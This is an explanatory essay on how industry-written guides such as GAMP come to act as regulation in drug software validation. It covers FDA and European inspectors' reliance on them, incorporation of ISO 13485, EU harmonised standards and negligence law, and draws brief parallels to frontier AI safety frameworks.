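# How industry-written frameworks become de facto regulation, and what that risks for AI

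## What it means for a private document to act as regulation

Governments often regulate technical industries by relying on documents that those industries wrote. Drug inspectors have long worked this way. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish safety policies, and several governments have written laws around them. In drug manufacturing, a company that uses software to control a tablet press must by law validate that software, which means producing written evidence that it works reliably. An industry association publishes a guide to this work called GAMP (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice). If the company devises its own tests instead and an inspector asks why, it needs an answer, even though no law requires anyone to use GAMP.

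The factory is imaginary, but inspectors do ask for such reasons. *Computerised Systems* (TGA, 2025), a slide deck from the Australian drug regulator, lists a missing "justification of approach employed" among common failings. Inspectors also judge whether the reasons are sound. *Computerised Systems Inspection Expectations* (Moody, 2013), a talk by an Irish inspector, describes a firm that decided not to test its electronic signatures and wrote down why. The inspectors rejected the reason because the document it was based on carried a disclaimer against relying on its contents.

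A guide in this position amounts to de facto regulation. It has no legal force of its own, but firms cannot safely ignore it because they must justify any departure to someone with power over them. The test is what a firm must do, prove or pay if it departs from the document. A manufacturer that skips GAMP has to validate its software some other way and prove that its method satisfies the law. This takes staff time and may delay the product if the inspector remains unconvinced. A manufacturer that follows GAMP already has much of its answer for the inspector. If firms can depart from a document without such consequences, it is only advice, however many of them follow it.

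Inspectors enforce the underlying legal requirement, which exists whether or not anyone has written a guide to it. Drug regulators call this the predicate rule. In a warning letter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) accused a manufacturer of weak computer controls and based the charge on a federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.68(b). ECA Foundation's *Equipment Qualification, Computer System Validation and Audit Trail* (2026) describes a letter to a Mexican company with the same charge, and adds that such letters always refer to that part of the federal regulations. In Britain, the medicines regulator, MHRA, sorted its 2016 inspection findings by section of the official manufacturing guide, and its examples of computer failings do not mention GAMP. The influence of a practice guide is therefore hard to measure, because the enforcement records might look much the same whether inspectors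 always thought in GAMP's terms or had never opened it.

### Who writes, changes and enforces each document

Five kinds of document can bear on the same piece of software, and they differ in who controls them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation | A legislature, or an agency using powers from the legislature | The same bodies, through a public procedure | Agencies and courts |
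| Regulator's guidance | The agency | The agency, usually with less procedure | Nobody directly; the agency enforces the underlying duty |
| Technical standard | A committee of a standards body | The committee | Nobody, until a contract, a certifier or a law takes it up |
| Association practice guide | An industry association | The association | Nobody directly; inspectors may ask a firm to defend its own approach |
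| Single-company framework | The company | The company, unless a law limits its freedom | The company, unless a law gives someone else the power |

In everyday usage, people mix up the categories in these rows. For example, *USP and GAMP Guide Laboratory Computerized Systems Integration Possible*, an article in the trade journal Spectroscopy, describes GAMP as "seen by many as a standard", although GAMP is an association's practice guide.

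A regulator's guidance is formally optional too. FDA's *Inspection Guides* state that a firm may use an alternative approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. Another example is FDA's draft guidance on responding to a Form 483, the list of problems an inspector leaves behind. The draft contained the standard disclaimer that guidance is only a recommendation. RAPS's *Industry groups seek changes to FDA guidance on Form 483 responses* reports that the drug industry lobby group PhRMA still asked the agency to state that manufacturers may take approaches the draft does not list. The request suggests that companies expected departures from the guidance to count against them despite the disclaimer.

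According to the *FAQ* of BASG, the Austrian drug regulator, national law requires validation without giving details. Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice adds requirements that are "still very roughly" formulated. A manual for inspectors describes what they expect to see, and GAMP describes how a firm might carry out the work. Each of these documents gives manufacturers more practical help than the one before it, but has less legal authority.

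Industry has an interest in keeping this division. ISPE, the engineers' association that publishes GAMP, asked regulators in 2025 to limit a revised Annex 11 to what they want to see and leave out how firms should achieve it, since many industry guides already cover that. It argued that fixed methods would discourage newer and better practice. That is a fair point about software, but the arrangement would also leave ISPE writing much of the text that firms work from.

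In AI, the private document is usually a frontier safety framework written by a single company. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models, though the exact legal definition varies by statute. A developer's framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Many frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. When Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed the field in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), American developers had made only voluntary safety commitments. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since required large developers to write a framework and follow it.

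### Degrees of reliance

An authority can lean on a private document lightly or heavily. The degrees run roughly in this order:

1. The authority ignores the document. British inspectors do not assess clinical-trial laboratories against the "good clinical laboratory practice" guides of non-government bodies, as Hunter (2016), in *2016 MHRA Laboratories Symposium*, told laboratory staff.
2. The authority cites it. BASG recommends GAMP to firms that ask how to validate a system.
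3. The authority trains its inspectors on it. PIC/S's *Good Practices for Computerised Systems in Regulated “GXP” Environments* (2007), a manual from an international body of drug inspectorates, reprints GAMP's table of software categories.
4. The authority presumes that followers comply. European authorities presume that a toy built to the official list of European standards meets the safety requirements those standards cover, unless someone shows otherwise.
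5. The authority makes the document binding by naming it in a law or regulation. California requires car air-conditioning repairers to own equipment that meets a standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers, an example from Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*.
6. The authority orders each firm to write its own document and keep to it. American meat and poultry plants must write their own food safety plans, under rules that Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, examine.

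Inspector training can spread a private text among regulators without a vote in any legislature. The PIC/S manual states that its advice is not mandatory, but also that firms should be able to "justify and defend" their methods. It tells inspectors to judge a site's technology partly by studying how the firm applies GAMP. A year later, the EU's clinical-trial inspectors agreed to use the manual as their reference for computer systems, according to the European Commission's *Annex III to Guidance for the Conduct of Good Clinical Practice Inspections* (2008). By then, an association's table had reached inspectors in two branches of drug regulation. The manual still leaves firms to use their judgement where the GAMP categories fit badly, and it warns that complex systems often span several of them.

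A presumption of conformity goes further than training because it moves the burden of proof. The authority has to show that a manufacturer that followed the guide falls short. Without the presumption, following the guide is good evidence, but the manufacturer still has to persuade the inspector. PIC/S stops just short of a presumption. It considers that firms which adopt its recommended practices can build records "capable of demonstrating compliance", but those records may still fail to demonstrate it.

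The last two degrees give private writing legal force, so strictly speaking they are no longer de facto regulation. A regulator that incorporates a standard by reference can first read it and decide whether it is good enough, but one that orders every firm to write a plan makes its rule before any of those plans exists.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and management-based regulation

In self-regulation, an industry or company writes and enforces its own rules. Clark and Hadfield, both then affiliated with OpenAI, argue that it lacks political accountability. They concede that self-regulators respond to politics, since many hope to avoid government rules. But nobody outside the industry or company has a formal right to inspect the results or demand better ones.

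Co-regulation supplies some of that oversight. The state delegates to a private body the power to regulate its members, as it does with bar associations for American lawyers and FINRA for brokers. A broker who breaks FINRA's rules answers first to FINRA, but FINRA holds its power on behalf of the government.

Management-based regulation puts a separate duty on each firm. Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. Technology-based rules target the firm's actions by specifying equipment or steps. Performance-based rules target the output by setting a result the firm must reach or avoid. Management-based rules target planning. The firm must study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. The regulator prescribes the topics the plan must cover but leaves the choice of measures to the firm.

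Their food example shows how much the firm decides. Under the American meat and poultry rules of 1996, a plant traces its production on a flow chart and lists the hazards at each stage. It identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then decides how often to check the limits and what to do when a check fails, and it keeps records throughout. The government does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples and make their own measurements. A plant breaks the rule if its plan falls short of the government's criteria, or if it ships contaminated food, even if its plan is in order.

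Those powers separate the arrangement from self-regulation. A plant that abandons a required plan breaks the law, not just a promise. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash call the government in this role a "meta-regulator", which directs firms to regulate themselves and reserves the power to judge whether they do it adequately. If a legislature left out the criteria for plans and the power to sample the product, a firm could comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it.

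The drawback is that this approach moves policy discretion from the regulator to the regulated firm, as Coglianese and Lazer wrote in a 2001 working paper, *Management-Based Regulation*. Their 2003 article, which has the same main title, finds the tradeoff worthwhile where firms differ greatly from one another and where regulators struggle to measure results directly. It also finds that the approach entangles public and private bodies more than other forms of regulation do, partly because people disagree about what good management is.

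Disclosure rules are a borderline case of management-based regulation. When a legislature makes firms publish information so that the public can make informed choices, Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure itself as the rule's goal. They count the same rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers notice and reduce the harm their firm does. The management-based rules they study go further by also requiring firms to act on what they learn.

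### Two hard cases

Suppliers may follow a guide solely because their customers insist on it. Clark and Hadfield describe how companies such as Nike, Apple and Walmart write standards on workplace safety and child labour into their contracts with suppliers, often in countries where public regulation works badly. Monitors visit the factories, and a supplier that falls short can be fined or lose the contract. These standards act as regulation by the test above, because a company with power over the supplier can penalise it for departing from them. But public authorities need not rely on the standards at all, so a document can have great practical force while ranking at the bottom of the scale of reliance. The supplier also has no official to appeal to, and the public has no say in the terms.

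Often the customer is passing on its own legal duty. Moody repeatedly reminded drug manufacturers that they remain responsible for validation even when a vendor does the work, and that they should ask which standards a software supplier uses. A software company that inspectors do not regulate may therefore follow GAMP because its customers have to answer for its product. If customers would still demand the guide after their legal duty was repealed, the market is doing the regulating. Otherwise, the demand is public regulation passed along by contract.

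The other hard case is a guide that the regulator cites but never checks firms against. BASG states that GAMP is not binding and "therefore GAMP is not inspected". The same page still recommends the guide, notes that industry representatives developed it with European and American authorities, and refers readers to it for the categories of software. It also states that an inspector must not advise a firm on how to validate its systems. An Austrian manufacturer that departs from GAMP will get no finding for the departure itself. But it must still satisfy an inspector whose expectations appear in the PIC/S manual, which includes the GAMP table, and it must work out its argument without the inspector's help. GAMP weakly passes the test in Austria because a firm that departs from it must supply extra proof. If officials praised a guide but never examined the work it covers, a firm could drop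 the guide without having to justify the decision, and the citation would not make the guide regulation.

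## How GAMP became what drug inspectors expect

GAMP began as the British drug industry's response to American inspectors. FDA first wrote rules for computers in drug factories in 1978, when it required manufacturers to check the data going in and coming out. ISPE's *Computers & Data Integrity in Drug Manufacturing*, a history of the rules up to 2016, describes how the agency's demands grew. In 1983 FDA gave its inspectors a manual, known as the Blue Book, that called for validation reports and for firms to understand the source code of their programs. Five policy guides from the same decade made these demands more official. Even so, one specialist cited in the history says computers received no significant attention until 1988.

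FDA also inspects foreign factories that supply the American market. Wyn (2021), in *Happy 30th Anniversary to the GAMP® Community of Practice!*, traces GAMP to "a number of pivotal US FDA inspections" in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1991 David Selby of Glaxo, Clive Tayler of Wellcome and Tony Margetts of ICI Pharmaceuticals brought together a small group of British experts, chaired by Selby, to work out how the industry could meet regulators' new expectations. ISPE's history links the group more narrowly to FDA's 1991 findings against British manufacturers, and lists both officials and company staff as members.

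Tony Trill was the principal inspector for computerised systems at the Medicines Control Agency, the forerunner of MHRA. According to Wyn, he suggested the acronym GAMP at the launch event and argued for the framework through the 1990s, which helped make it a point of reference for suppliers, manufacturers and regulators. Wyn writes in ISPE's own magazine and has reason to be generous. Still, a manufacturer choosing between GAMP and its own method would have known that a senior inspector had named GAMP.

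The founders wrote first for software suppliers. Margetts led the team behind the GAMP Supplier Guide, which went to members on 1 March 1994 and to the public a year later. This focus made sense because suppliers write the code and hold much of the evidence that validation needs. According to ISPE's history, the early editions divided the tasks between supplier and customer and included templates for the main documents. They also tied the amount of validation to the type of software, so a commercially proven program that users could not change needed less work. Much of this was adapted for drug factories from general software quality standards such as ISO 9001.

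Suppliers had little say in the guide at first. They could attend conferences and comment on drafts, but the drug companies met without them. In 1995 the British regulator backed a separate Supplier Forum, which merged into GAMP in 1998.

European regulators had meanwhile left room for such a guide. Annex 11, the EU's first rules on computers in drug manufacturing, came out in 1992 and ran to four pages. It required validation reports but did not explain how to validate a system or what to demand of a supplier, and some readers soon found it too concise. APV, a Germany-based association of pharmaceutical technologists, published a longer commentary in 1996. GAMP reprinted that commentary as an appendix, so firms could use the industry's guide to learn how to apply the official rules.

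GAMP became part of ISPE in 2000, which gave the guide an international association to publish and promote it. New editions then widened its reach. GAMP 4, from late 2001, extended the advice from manufacturing to every area under "good practice" rules, including laboratories and clinical trials. GAMP 5, which was built around risk management, came out in 2008, with a second edition in 2022. A separate GAMP guide to artificial intelligence followed in July 2025.

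### What regulators took from it

In the United States, problems with an FDA rule created an opportunity for GAMP. The rule, Part 11, took effect in August 1997 and set the conditions under which the agency accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. Its requirements included validation and audit trails, which are automatic logs of who changed a record and when. FDA's guidance *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) lists the complaints that followed, including that the rule, on some readings, would restrict useful technology, cost far more than its drafters had foreseen, and discourage innovation "without providing a significant public health benefit".

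FDA had published its own draft guidance on validation, terminology, time stamps, record maintenance and electronic copies, and had met many times with an industry coalition. In February 2003 it withdrew all five drafts and said it did not intend to reissue them. In August it announced that it would not enforce Part 11's requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and record copying while it re-examined the rule. Firms still had to meet the underlying duties in other regulations, and FDA went on enforcing the rest of Part 11, such as the limits on who may use a system. It advised firms to base the extent of validation on a documented risk assessment. For example, a word processor used only to write procedures would not need validating. For further guidance, it referred firms to its own general guide to software validation and to "industry guidance such as the GAMP 4 Guide".

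The agency had withdrawn its specialised draft on validation and within six months was recommending the industry's text. That retreat may or may not have been capture, but besides GAMP, firms still had FDA's general guide from 2002, which by ISPE's account closely resembled GAMP in scope and method. ISPE also suggests that industry was partly to blame for Part 11's troubles because it underestimated the changes and costs involved.

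FDA presented the 2003 policy as a stopgap until it could revise the rule. FDA's 2026 guidance for medical device makers, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, still refers anyone confused about Part 11 to the 2003 document.

Inspectors in other countries got their own manual when the PIC/S guide to computerised systems came into force on 1 September 2003, a few weeks after FDA's guidance. The 2007 version borrows much more from industry than the table of software categories. It reprints GAMP 4's thirteen-step list of what the user of a system must do and adapts GAMP's diagram of which test checks which specification. Most of its section on staff and training comes from the APV commentary, "with judicious editing". It also refers inspectors to the commentary in GAMP for "the common industry interpretation of Annex 11", so an inspector looking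 for help with the official rule could end up reading what industry thought it meant.

An industry association can update its guide whenever it likes, but regulators who copied from it have to revise their own text or it goes out of date. PIC/S had to get permission to reproduce the GAMP 4 table, and its 2007 manual still contains it, although ISPE replaced GAMP 4 in 2008 and revised the replacement in 2022.

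Other agencies made shorter references. MHRA recommended GAMP 5 in its 2015 guidance on data integrity, according to ISPE's history. Health Canada's *Annex 11 to the good manufacturing practices guide* refers firms to the PIC/S manual for more on validation and accepts similar approaches if they are "justified based on good science". Canadian firms that follow this reference reach GAMP's table through the manual.

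ISPE's history goes further and concludes that the essential concepts of the industry guides "eventually found their way into the regulations". Some evidence supports this. When the EU revised Annex 11 in 2011, it tied the extent of validation to a risk assessment, and GAMP had been scaling validation to the type of software since the mid-1990s. But the order of events does not prove influence. FDA had started its own risk-based programme for drug manufacturing in 2002. GAMP's founders were also responding to FDA, which had asked for validation reports in its 1983 Blue Book, eleven years before the first GAMP guide. By the 2000s, regulators and industry were each working from texts that the other had shaped.

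ISPE also commented on individual words in MHRA's draft guidance on data integrity. It recommended replacing "checking and cross-checks" with "reviewing or reviews", and asked the agency to define "static data" and "dynamic data". Definitions would help everyone who has to follow the guidance. Replacing "checking" with "reviewing" could matter more, depending on how much work inspectors think each word requires.

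### What the categories ask of a firm

The table that PIC/S reprints sorts software by how much of it is peculiar to one customer.

| GAMP 4 category | What it covers | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating system | The software that runs the computer itself | Records the version; tests it indirectly by testing the application |
| 2. Firmware | Software built into an instrument | Records the version and any settings, calibrates the instrument and checks it against the user's requirements |
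| 3. Standard package | A program used as sold | Records the version and checks it against the requirements; considers a supplier audit for critical and complex uses |
| 4. Configurable package | A program that the customer adapts through its settings | Records the version and settings and checks them against the requirements; normally audits the supplier for critical and complex uses |
| 5. Custom software | A program written for one customer | Audits the supplier and validates the complete system |

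The reasoning is that when a program has many users, they have already done much of its testing. If thousands of laboratories run the same version with the same settings, somebody has probably run into its worst faults. A custom program has only one customer, who must look for all its faults.

The scheme has not always been easy to apply. In 2005 the GAMP group published a separate guide for laboratories that sorted their equipment into seven categories. *New GAMP Good Practice Guide*, an article announcing the guide's successor, says this made laboratory systems hard to compare with a firm's other systems, which used the standard five categories.

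Buying a spectrometer shows what the categories mean in practice. A spectrometer identifies and measures substances by how they interact with light, and a computer controls it and stores the results. Spectroscopy's *Dracula Rises From The Grave* (2026), a polemic by two validation specialists, follows such a system through the established method. The laboratory in the example will use the spectrometer to confirm the identity of raw materials and measure the active ingredient in a drug.

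The laboratory first determines that it needs to validate the system, because a wrong result in either use could let a bad batch through. Staff then write a user requirements specification, a numbered list of what the system must do. The list covers several areas, including the range of wavelengths, the path of the data from measurement to storage, electronic signatures and backups. Staff write a general version to help them choose a product, then revise it after trying a prototype.

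Assuming the software is configurable and so falls into category 4, the laboratory assesses the supplier before buying it. PIC/S explains that tests at the customer's site give only limited assurance about a complex system's hidden functions and code, so the customer has to find out how the supplier built and tested it. According to the Spectroscopy article, a quality certificate is not enough, and PIC/S likewise warns that certification may be inadequate for critical systems. PIC/S treats supplier audits as good practice but does not require them, and notes that a minority of suppliers do not respond to audit requests.

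Testing has three stages. Installation qualification checks that the laboratory has the right components, correctly installed. Operational qualification compares the system's functions with the functional specification, the supplier's detailed account of what the product does. Performance qualification tests the whole system in its working environment against the laboratory's own requirements.

Suppose requirement 12 is that the system must log every change to a result, with the analyst's name, the time and the old value. The laboratory writes a test script. A trained analyst then logs in, measures a sample, changes the result and checks the audit trail entry against the expected entry in the script. The paperwork links the script to requirement 12, so an inspector can start from any requirement and find the test that covers it, or see that there isn't one.

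The main documents in the file are a validation plan and a summary report. The plan, written at the start, sets out what the laboratory intends to do. The report describes what it did, explains any problems and releases the system for use. The laboratory also records the settings it chose and the training of its users, and it assesses and approves every later change. For a simple category 3 instrument, the Spectroscopy paper proposes putting the whole validation in a single document, which staff approve once before the work and once after it.

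If the laboratory commissions its own program instead, the software falls into category 5, and a supplier audit becomes a firm expectation. GAMP 4's list makes the user responsible for ensuring that someone reviews the source code. The PIC/S checklist for inspectors calls for commented code, the expected inputs and outputs of each module, and proof that the tests included invalid data and values at the limits. It also covers how the user would obtain the code of a program it had bought.

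Many real systems combine category 4 and category 5 software. The laboratory might buy a configurable package and add one custom calculation that turns a reading into a concentration. Under GAMP, it treats the calculation as category 5 and everything else as category 4. It therefore puts more effort into checking the calculation, which the package's other users haven't tested, though PIC/S would also want the firm to consider the risks of the system as a whole.

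PIC/S tells inspectors that a missing system description, inadequate validation, and no evidence that the supplier controlled the quality of its software may together amount to "either a critical or a major deficiency". An inspector may also have reason to have an old system switched off if the firm lacks adequate evidence for it.

### Who writes GAMP, and whether it works

Volunteers write the guides. ISPE's *Guidance Document Teams* credits them by name, with the companies they worked for at the time, and thanks reviewers "from both industry and regulatory agencies" for commenting on drafts. Drug makers have worked alongside software suppliers and service providers since the 1990s, and their interests differ. Drug makers gain if validation becomes cheaper, but consultants who sell validation do not, and a large supplier may welcome demands that a smaller rival would struggle to meet. This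 mix of interests gives some protection against a guide that simply reduces the industry's burden, though patients have no obvious place in it.

ISPE's *What is GAMP®?* says that its guidance "does not define a prescriptive method or a standard". By that description, GAMP contains nothing for a product to comply with. A supplier can follow good practice and provide useful evidence, but only the drug company can validate the system, because only it knows the intended use. Vendors and regulators have blurred the line between guidance and standard. *What is GAMP 5 compliance*, a page by the software vendor ManageEngine, calls GAMP "the globally recognized framework for validating computerized systems" in regulated industries, and the PIC/S manual describes it as "widely used as an industry standard".

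It is much harder to say whether GAMP has made medicines better. Wyn's history lists thirty years of guides and working groups, and ISPE's history of the rules concludes that regulation brought needed changes to the industry. Neither gives figures on defects, recalls or harm to patients. The case for GAMP rests on the sensible reasoning that a firm that specifies what it needs, questions its supplier and tests the result should catch faults it would otherwise miss.

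There is much better evidence for GAMP's influence on regulators than for its influence on drugs, which would be difficult to measure. So many agencies recommend the guide that any firm that ignored it would probably be unusual in other ways too, and those differences would affect a comparison. Inspection results would not settle the question either, because inspectors look for documents, and a firm could improve its record by keeping better files without making better tablets.

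### The fight over paperwork

Validation produces a lot of paperwork, and medical device makers told FDA that they wanted clearer expectations and a more flexible approach. FDA responded with guidance called Computer Software Assurance, issued in September 2025. On 3 February 2026 it replaced the guidance with a version that fits its new device rules, which incorporate the international standard ISO 13485. The guidance covers software that device makers use in production or in managing quality. It does not cover drug manufacturing, though some of its supporters have promoted it there.

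Under this approach, the firm asks what would happen if a function failed. FDA calls the function a high process risk if the failure could foreseeably compromise safety. One of its examples is software that automatically reorders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is high if the software also checks the materials before use, but not if a qualified person checks them, because that person should catch any mix-up.

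The firm then chooses tests that match the risk. For high risks, FDA suggests scripted testing, where the tester follows written steps, or a mix of scripted and unscripted testing. For lower risks, the tester can often explore the program without a script. The firm still writes down the intended use, the risk, what it tested, what went wrong, its conclusion, and who did the work and when. FDA's sample record is for a spreadsheet that charts product defects. The tester typed words into a field meant for numbers and got an error. The firm added a rule that accepts only numbers, and the spreadsheet passed a second test. The whole record would fit on about a page. FDA also recommends relying on logs the software already keeps instead of paper documents and screenshots.

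In a footnote to this guidance, FDA lists the second edition of GAMP 5 among the resources that manufacturers "may refer to" for testing methods and validation approaches. FDA relied on GAMP just as lightly in 2003. The citation is not an approval of any method, let alone any vendor's product.

The Spectroscopy article raises sixteen objections to using the new approach in drug laboratories. Several concern missing or misplaced steps. According to the article, FDA's scheme has no user requirements specification or validation plan, and it leaves supplier assessment until late in the process, although a laboratory should assess suppliers before buying. The article also objects that FDA considers only software, whereas a spectrometer system includes the instrument, the network, the written procedures and the trained staff. Its most serious objection is to unscripted testing, because without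 written steps nobody can repeat the test, and an auditor who arrives two years later cannot tell how thorough it was.

They also deny that device makers had a problem. FDA's 2002 guide already recommended the least burdensome approach, and GAMP 5 has scaled validation to risk since 2008. They think manufacturers who complained about the burden had misread the existing guidance. They may be right about the texts, but if firms kept producing more paper than the guides required, one likely reason is that they were writing for the inspector. Extra documentation wastes money, but too little may lead to an inspection finding, and a guide that permits less work does little to reduce that fear.

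The article shows how people come to treat optional advice as mandatory. It claims that to meet regulations and regulatory expectations, "we must use scripted testing for Pharma". As evidence, it cites two clauses of the PIC/S manual, whose advice is expressly not mandatory, and a draft of Annex 11 that had not taken effect. The advice to use scripts is probably sound in practice, since an inspector trained on the manual may well ask for them. But people in the industry added the word "must" when reading a manual that does not contain the obligation.

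The critics have the stronger argument about the spectrometer. FDA treats software that analyses a product "with limited or no additional human awareness or review" as high risk. Drug laboratories have a second person review results, so a firm could argue that its spectrometer belongs in the lower class and test it without scripts. But a reviewer may have no way to tell that a plausible concentration came from a faulty calculation. A repeatable test with a known answer would expose the fault. FDA's approach seems more sensible for a spreadsheet that draws charts, where a page of numbered steps adds little.

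### Europe's unfinished rules

European regulators are moving toward more detail. A revision of *Annex 11* that the EU and PIC/S put out for comment in 2025 runs to nineteen pages, up from four in 1992. It would require firms to show executed test scripts and, where relevant, "screen dumps", to trace every test to a requirement or specification, and to write scripts in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. A company that makes devices for America and drugs for Europe could find the American regulator discouraging screenshots while the European one asks for them.

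The draft would also make it harder for a firm to use its own method. Under the PIC/S manual, a firm should have a method it can defend, but under the draft's new clause on alternative practices, it would need to have "proven and documented" that its method gives the same or a higher level of control. This is close to the earlier test for de facto regulation, except that the regulator would write the measures.

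Much of this detail is practical instruction of the kind GAMP has supplied since Annex 11 first appeared, which helps explain why ISPE asked regulators to leave methods to industry guides. If regulators adopt the draft, GAMP will probably adapt to it, and firms will still want help following it. But GAMP's writers would have less freedom to decide what good validation looks like.

The revision of Annex 11 is far from finished, and the 2011 version remains in force. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from a conference in April that the drafting group had sorted around 2,900 comments but had yet to review them in detail. The inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency has since published a work plan for 2026 to 2028. As summarised in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the plan doesn't list Annex 11 among the chapters and annexes due by the end of 2026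 or by the end of 2028.

Annex 22, a new set of rules on artificial intelligence in drug manufacturing, is further along. By April, the inspectors had finished reviewing the comments on it and planned to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026. The main dispute was over large language models. Many commenters objected to a flat ban on particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on how a firm uses a system and what controls surround it. The agency planned a June workshop with industry associations to consider whether such an approach could cover generative AI. In mid-November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described the annex as a draft.

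ISPE had published its own guide to AI by July 2025, when regulators opened Annex 22 for comment. ISPE advertises the guide as "the single source for a holistic interpretation" of how to develop and use AI in regulated work, with additional concepts for areas that existing guidance does not cover. Manufacturers who had to decide in 2026 how to validate an AI system could therefore consult ISPE's guide while Annex 22 was still unfinished, much as their predecessors had turned to GAMP when Annex 11 gave them too little guidance.

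## The legal routes by which private rules gain force

FDA recommended GAMP but left drug makers free to validate their software some other way. It made ISO 13485, an international standard for managing quality in medical device factories, part of federal regulations, so device makers must follow it. A private text can also gain force without becoming law. Authorities may presume that firms that follow it comply with the law, courts may treat following it as evidence of reasonable care, and customers or insurers may write it into their contracts. These routes differ in how far a firm can still argue that its own method was just as good.

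### Incorporation by reference

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires US federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus" bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president. The Office's Circular A-119 requires a consensus body to be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals and seek general agreement, though not unanimity. A policy that one company writes for itself does not qualify for this preference, although an agency may still choose to use it.

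An agency normally publishes a proposal and takes comments before it incorporates a standard. FDA proposed its rule for device makers in February 2022, received fewer than 100 comments, and then issued the final rule (FDA, 2024). The rule took effect on 2 February 2026, and inspectors switched to a new inspection process the same day, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The standard now has the same legal force as if FDA had printed it in the regulation.

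FDA had worked with the ISO committee on the agency's previous device rules, issued in 1996, and considered the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 "substantially similar" to them. Many manufacturers were already following both because they sold devices abroad. FDA estimated that ending the duplication would save about $532 million a year, net of costs.

FDA adopted the standard with limits. Where the standard conflicts with the federal statute, the statute prevails, so manufacturers must read ISO's phrase "safety and performance" as the statutory "safety and effectiveness". The standard's explanatory notes are not binding, and neither are the other standards it mentions, apart from one clause of definitions. FDA also added requirements of its own, so a firm can satisfy ISO 13485 in full and still break the American rule.

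A manufacturer can argue that a clause does not apply to its product, that the clause conflicts with the statute, or that it did what the clause requires. It can also ask a court to find that FDA exceeded its powers. But it can no longer defend itself by showing that a different quality system works equally well. The standard's requirement to validate production software, for instance, is now law, although FDA's guidance on how to validate it remains optional.

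The rule names the 2016 edition. Under federal rules, an agency incorporates only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved. If ISO publishes a new edition, American manufacturers must keep following the 2016 one until FDA amends its regulation through the usual public procedure. If the regulation instead named "the latest edition", an ISO committee could vote to change American firms' legal duties without any agency evaluating the new text.

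Reed Smith, a law firm, complained in a blog post that FDA no longer drafts the rules and "no longer has to bother with the niceties" of public rulemaking. The firm is mostly right about drafting. FDA has a seat on the ISO committee and can add or override clauses, but it now starts from a text that others control. The claim about procedure is wrong, since FDA must repeat public rulemaking for every edition it adopts. Tying the rule to one edition also creates a practical problem, because exporters will again have to follow two versions if other countries adopt a new edition before FDA does.

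### Presumption of conformity

European law usually leaves firms a choice. The case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains that since 1985, EU legislators have written only the essential requirements for many products and left the technical details to private standards bodies. The Commission asks a body such as CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, to draft a standard. The Commission then checks the draft against its request and publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, which triggers the presumption of conformity. More than 3,600 of these "harmonised" standards support EU law, according to a Commission text published by Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's European affairs committee. The EU AI Act uses harmonised standards in the same way.

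A dispute over crushed rock settled the legal status of such standards. Irish Asphalt supplied the rock that James Elliott Construction laid under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. Cracks made the building unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. An Irish court found that pyrite in the rock had caused the damage and that the rock failed the harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur. Irish Asphalt appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court asked for guidance on whether only the tests named in the standard, carried out at the time of supply, could prove a breach. It also asked whether a court had to presume that rock made to the standard was fit for sale.

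In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the standard as "part of EU law", although a private body had written it and its use was voluntary. The Court reasoned that authorities need the standard to decide whether a product gets the presumption of conformity, and that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting. Yet the standard referred to a separate CEN document for the sulphur test, and CEN had adopted that document without a request from the Commission. A public body may therefore supervise a standard's main text closely and still let in other texts through cross-references.

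The ruling did not help Irish Asphalt. The Court held that the presumption lets a product onto the market but does not settle whether a seller met the terms of a contract. A national court can therefore accept other tests carried out later, and need not presume that a product made to the standard is fit for sale.

A harmonised standard can cap what a government may require of manufacturers, even though they may prove in another way that they meet the essential requirements. National governments may not demand more from a product that meets the standard. Germany demanded more from certain construction products, and the Court ruled against it in 2014.

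The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes a Commission proposal of October 2026 to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions and let other standards organisations contribute. It could make more private texts eligible for this route, so much would depend on those conditions.

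### Negligence and the weak common practice

Courts may also look at an industry's habits after something has gone wrong. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for New York towing barges of coal, and two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather forecasts. Other tugs that heard them had taken shelter.

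The trial judge found that almost all tugs carried radios, so the owner had fallen short of the trade's custom. On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand found no such custom, since only one company supplied its tugs with radios. He still held the owner liable, because a reliable set cost little and would have kept the barges out of the storm. Hand wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". The case technically concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but American courts have since used it as a leading authority on negligence.

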